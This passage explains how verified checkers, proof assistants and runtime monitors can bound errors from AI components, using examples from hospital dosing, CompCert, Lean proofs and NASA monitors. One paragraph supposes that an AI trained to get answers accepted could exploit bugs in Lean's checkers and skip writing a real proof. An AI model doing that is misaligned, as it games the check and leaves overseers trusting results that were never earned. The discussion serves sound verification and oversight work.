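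The hospital now uses a language model to read referral letters and enter the weight. One letter gives the child's weight as 44 lb, which is 20 kg, but the model enters 44 kg. The calculator returns 660 mg, more than twice the right dose. The theorem still holds, because 660 mg is the correct dose for someone who weighs 44 kg.

Comparing the entry with the child's age or last recorded weight might catch this mistake. A range check would not, since many patients weigh 44 kg. The calculator should still check the range, because the proof assumes a weight between 3 and 150 kg and the model could enter 4,400.

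### When AI alters the output

Suppose instead that a nurse enters the weight correctly. The calculator returns 300 mg every 6 hours, and a language model rewrites this as friendly instructions for the parents. If the model writes "every 4 hours", the child could receive 1,800 mg a day instead of 1,200 mg. The calculator met its specification, but the theorem does not cover the instructions the parents read.

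The hospital can test the model, but tests give weaker evidence than a proof. As in the earlier example, 3,000 correct instructions would show only that the error rate is below about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a hospital that issues 100,000 instructions a year could still send out about 100 wrong ones.

### When AI proposes and verified software checks

The guarantee can cover an AI's answers if verified code checks each one before anyone uses it. Suppose a neural network has to sort the list 5, 2, 9, 2. The checker accepts the network's output only if the items are in order and each value occurs as often as in the original list.

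| Network's output | In order? | Same items? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 5, 9 | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| 2, 5, 2, 9 | No | Yes | Reject |
| 2, 5, 9 | Yes | No | Reject |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Yes | No | Reject |

Engineers prove that any output the checker accepts is the sorted version of the original list. As with a clip, retraining the network does not invalidate the proof. But the check rejects every wrong answer, whereas a clip only limits the harm from a wrong correction.

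The checker must get the original list directly. If the network supplied its own copy, it could drop a 2 from both that copy and its output and still pass.

Sorting a list doesn't require AI, and checking the result takes only moderately less work than sorting. For a million items, checking the order takes about a million comparisons, while sorting takes roughly 20 million. The arrangement is more useful when answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, factoring 8,051 by hand takes many attempts, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

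### An untrusted part inside a verified compiler

The CompCert compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, has used this arrangement for years, though with conventional code instead of AI. According to its manual, the developers proved that if the compiler finishes without reporting an error, the resulting code behaves in a way that the source program allows. The proof doesn't cover running time or memory use, so a correctly compiled controller could still miss a deadline. It also leaves out some steps at either end of compilation, such as the final assembling and linking.

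The compiler assigns a program's variables to registers, the processor's small and very fast storage locations. Two variables conflict, and cannot share a register, if the program ever needs both values at once. Suppose variable a conflicts with b, and b with c, but a and c do not conflict. The compiler can put a and c in register 1 and b in register 2. If it put both a and b in register 1, storing one would overwrite the other, and the program would then calculate with a wrong value.

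Good methods for this task are hard to prove correct. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, explains that CompCert therefore uses an unproved routine and passes its answer to a small, proved checker. The checker confirms that:

1. no two conflicting variables share a location;
2. no variable is in a register that it must avoid, such as one that a function call will overwrite;
3. each variable is in the right kind of location, for whole numbers or for decimals.

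If any test fails, compilation stops. Proved code also builds the list of conflicts, because an untrusted routine could leave one out and still pass the tests.

Leroy states the general principle for a source program S, compiled code C and a checker called Validate. Engineers prove that

Validate(S, C) = true ⟹ C preserves the behaviour of S

They then build a compiler that releases C only when Validate returns true. This guarantee is as strong as a proof of the whole compiler, no matter how the untrusted part produced C.

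*Validating Register Allocation and Spilling* (Rideau and Leroy, 2010) extends the check to more of the task, including moving values between registers and memory. The checker works backwards through both versions of the code, tracking which variable must equal which register for the results to match. Developers can try new allocation methods without redoing any proofs.

A neural network could replace the unproved routine, but the connection to it would need care. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) notes that some of the ways CompCert calls external algorithms could introduce errors. A proof may treat the external program as a mathematical function, which always gives the same output for the same input, but a language model may give different outputs. If the compiler called the model twice, it could check one output and use another,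 so it has to store the output it checks and use that copy.

### The AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Proof assistants apply the same idea to mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked against the basic rules of logic. In practice, software does the checking. In the proof assistant Lean, a small program called the kernel must accept every proof, whether a person or an AI found it.

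On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, Lean's users certified it as correct. They did not have to read the 17 million lines. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they established four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had already examined it.
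2. The code compiles. Dozens of people confirmed this.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes.

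A checker for a capable AI's work must be better than one for catching ordinary bugs, such as those in a register allocator, because an AI trained to get its answers accepted might learn to exploit a gap in the check. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and people found several in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some worried that an AI agent would use such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this unasked.

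Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, of which there are now 36, and by building verified checkers. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided set theory is consistent. The checks also ran on an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

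### Where checking stops helping

A checker enforces only what the specification requires. For example, if a hospital sorts patient records by age and the checker compares only the ages, an output that attaches the wrong names to the right ages would pass.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a mathematical example. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. A natural-looking version in Lean also allows zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any proof of it.

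A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the weak statement. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena found that in around 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that the code did, but a reader who saw only that it passed Lean's checks could be misled.

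Even reading the statement that was proved can be hard. One AI-written proof covers the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena reported meeting no one who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are the exceptional cases. The Riemann hypothesis was easier to certify because experts had already examined its statement.

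Some tasks also have no quick check. CompCert's checker confirms that a register assignment is safe, but not that it is the fastest possible. Proving that could take as long as finding the fastest assignment. To confirm that a summary of a 400-page medical record leaves out nothing important, someone has to read the record, and a forecast of tomorrow's temperature can't be checked until tomorrow.

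Requiring evidence along with the answer can make checking less work. Leroy describes proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it meets its specification, and the user's computer checks the proof. This helps only if someone can write a formal specification.

A checker can reject an answer without supplying a better one. By Leroy's definition, a compiler that always reports an error counts as verified, although it is useless. Checkers can also reject correct answers, since no program can decide in every case whether two programs behave alike. Engineers therefore have to measure how often the AI's answers pass and decide what happens when one doesn't. When a compilation fails, an engineer can fix the problem, but an aircraft in flight needs a fallback, as in the Simplex architecture. If the fallback for sorting is an ordinary sorting program, the system always returns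 a correct list, and the AI affects only the speed.

### Learned agents with validated solvers

Engineering simulations rarely have a formal proof, but a validated solver can serve as the check. GURU, the design by Grosvenor and colleagues mentioned in the previous section, uses one this way. To simulate airflow around an aircraft, its learned models propose the shape, the grid of calculation points and the solver's settings. A rules engine written in ordinary code checks units, ranges and grid quality. A conventional flow solver then runs the simulation and shows whether the calculation converges, or settles on an answer.

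In a test of 100 cases on previously unseen aircraft shapes, the share of simulations that converged rose from under 1% to 74%. Each case had one attempt, so about a quarter produced no usable result. In one case, a learned model predicted a 90% chance of success, and the simulation failed. Because the solver had to confirm the prediction, the mistake wasted computing time but did not produce a false result.

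The rules also improved the results. On 312 aircraft surfaces, turning them off cut the share of the surface with a fine enough grid from 98% to 85%. That test used an earlier version of the grid generator, and Grosvenor and colleagues have not repeated it on the current one.

Convergence is a weaker check than a proof. A converged simulation can still be inaccurate if the grid is too coarse or the equations leave out important physics. The input can also be wrong, because GURU uses language models to translate a user's request into structured records. If a user asks for a flight at 40 km and the model records 4 km, the simulation can pass every check and describe the wrong flight, so someone still has to compare the record with the request.

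GURU's safeguards are also incomplete outside fluid simulation and space operations. The rule that would block dangerous commands to a small nuclear reactor has been designed but not implemented. In simulations of aircraft teams, the controller is penalised when aircraft come too close together, but no verified rule keeps them apart. Grosvenor and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet produced an assurance case that follows the relevant standards.

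### Verifying the monitor itself

A runtime monitor can protect users from a learned controller only if the monitor's code is correct. NASA engineers write some monitors in a language called Copilot, which generates C code from a short specification. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025) present CopilotVerifier, a tool that proves that the C code and the specification give the same outputs for the same inputs.

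The tool found several bugs in Copilot. In one, the specification defined the sign of zero as 0, but the generated code returned 1. Engineers have also used the tool to verify monitors that flew on NASA drones and warned of dangerous flight mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. They relied on randomised tests, not a proof, to show that the monitors stayed within their time and memory limits.

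Scott and colleagues distinguish this proof from showing that the monitor enforces the right property. Their example is a thermostat that turns on the heating when the average of the last five readings falls below 18 °C. Suppose all five readings are 19.5 °C, and the room suddenly cools to 13 °C. The average is 18.2 °C after one cold reading and 16.9 °C after two, so the heating comes on only after the second. If a monitor for a dangerous machine averaged its readings this way, it could respond too late even if its code matched the specification exactly.

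The proof can also depend on an assumption about the input. Adding 1 to the largest signed 32-bit integer, 2,147,483,647, has no defined result in C. The verifier rejects code that might do this unless the user adds the assumption that the input never reaches that value. If an AI system supplies the input, ordinary code has to enforce the limit first, or the proof will apply only when the AI's output stays below it.

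### Why nobody can clip a sentence

Clipping a numerical correction works because its size can be measured. Text has no comparable measure, since a small change of wording can reverse the meaning. For example, deleting "not" from the approved instruction "Do not exceed 300 mg per dose" would turn it into an instruction to exceed that dose.

| Language model's version | Change in wording | Change in meaning |
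|---|---|---|
| Do exceed 300 mg per dose | One word removed | Reversed |
| Do not exceed 3000 mg per dose | One digit added | Limit 10 times higher |
| Do not exceed 300 g per dose | One letter removed | Limit 1,000 times higher |
| Each dose should contain at most 300 mg | Most words changed | None |

A rule that let the model change only one word would permit the three dangerous versions and block the harmless one. Code that compared the numbers and units would catch the second and third versions but miss the first. Engineers could train another network to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, but the patient's safety would then depend on that network.

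Changing one character can change the meaning of a Lean proof or a C program, but software can check both because formal rules define what each line means. Everyday English has no such rules, so a strict guarantee requires restricting what the model can write. For example, ordinary code can insert the calculator's dose and interval into a sentence that a pharmacist has approved, while the model chooses only the language and reading level.

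A fixed sentence may not answer parents' follow-up questions. The hospital can let the model reply, with the calculator's exact output displayed beside the reply, but this protects the child only if the parents notice when the two disagree.
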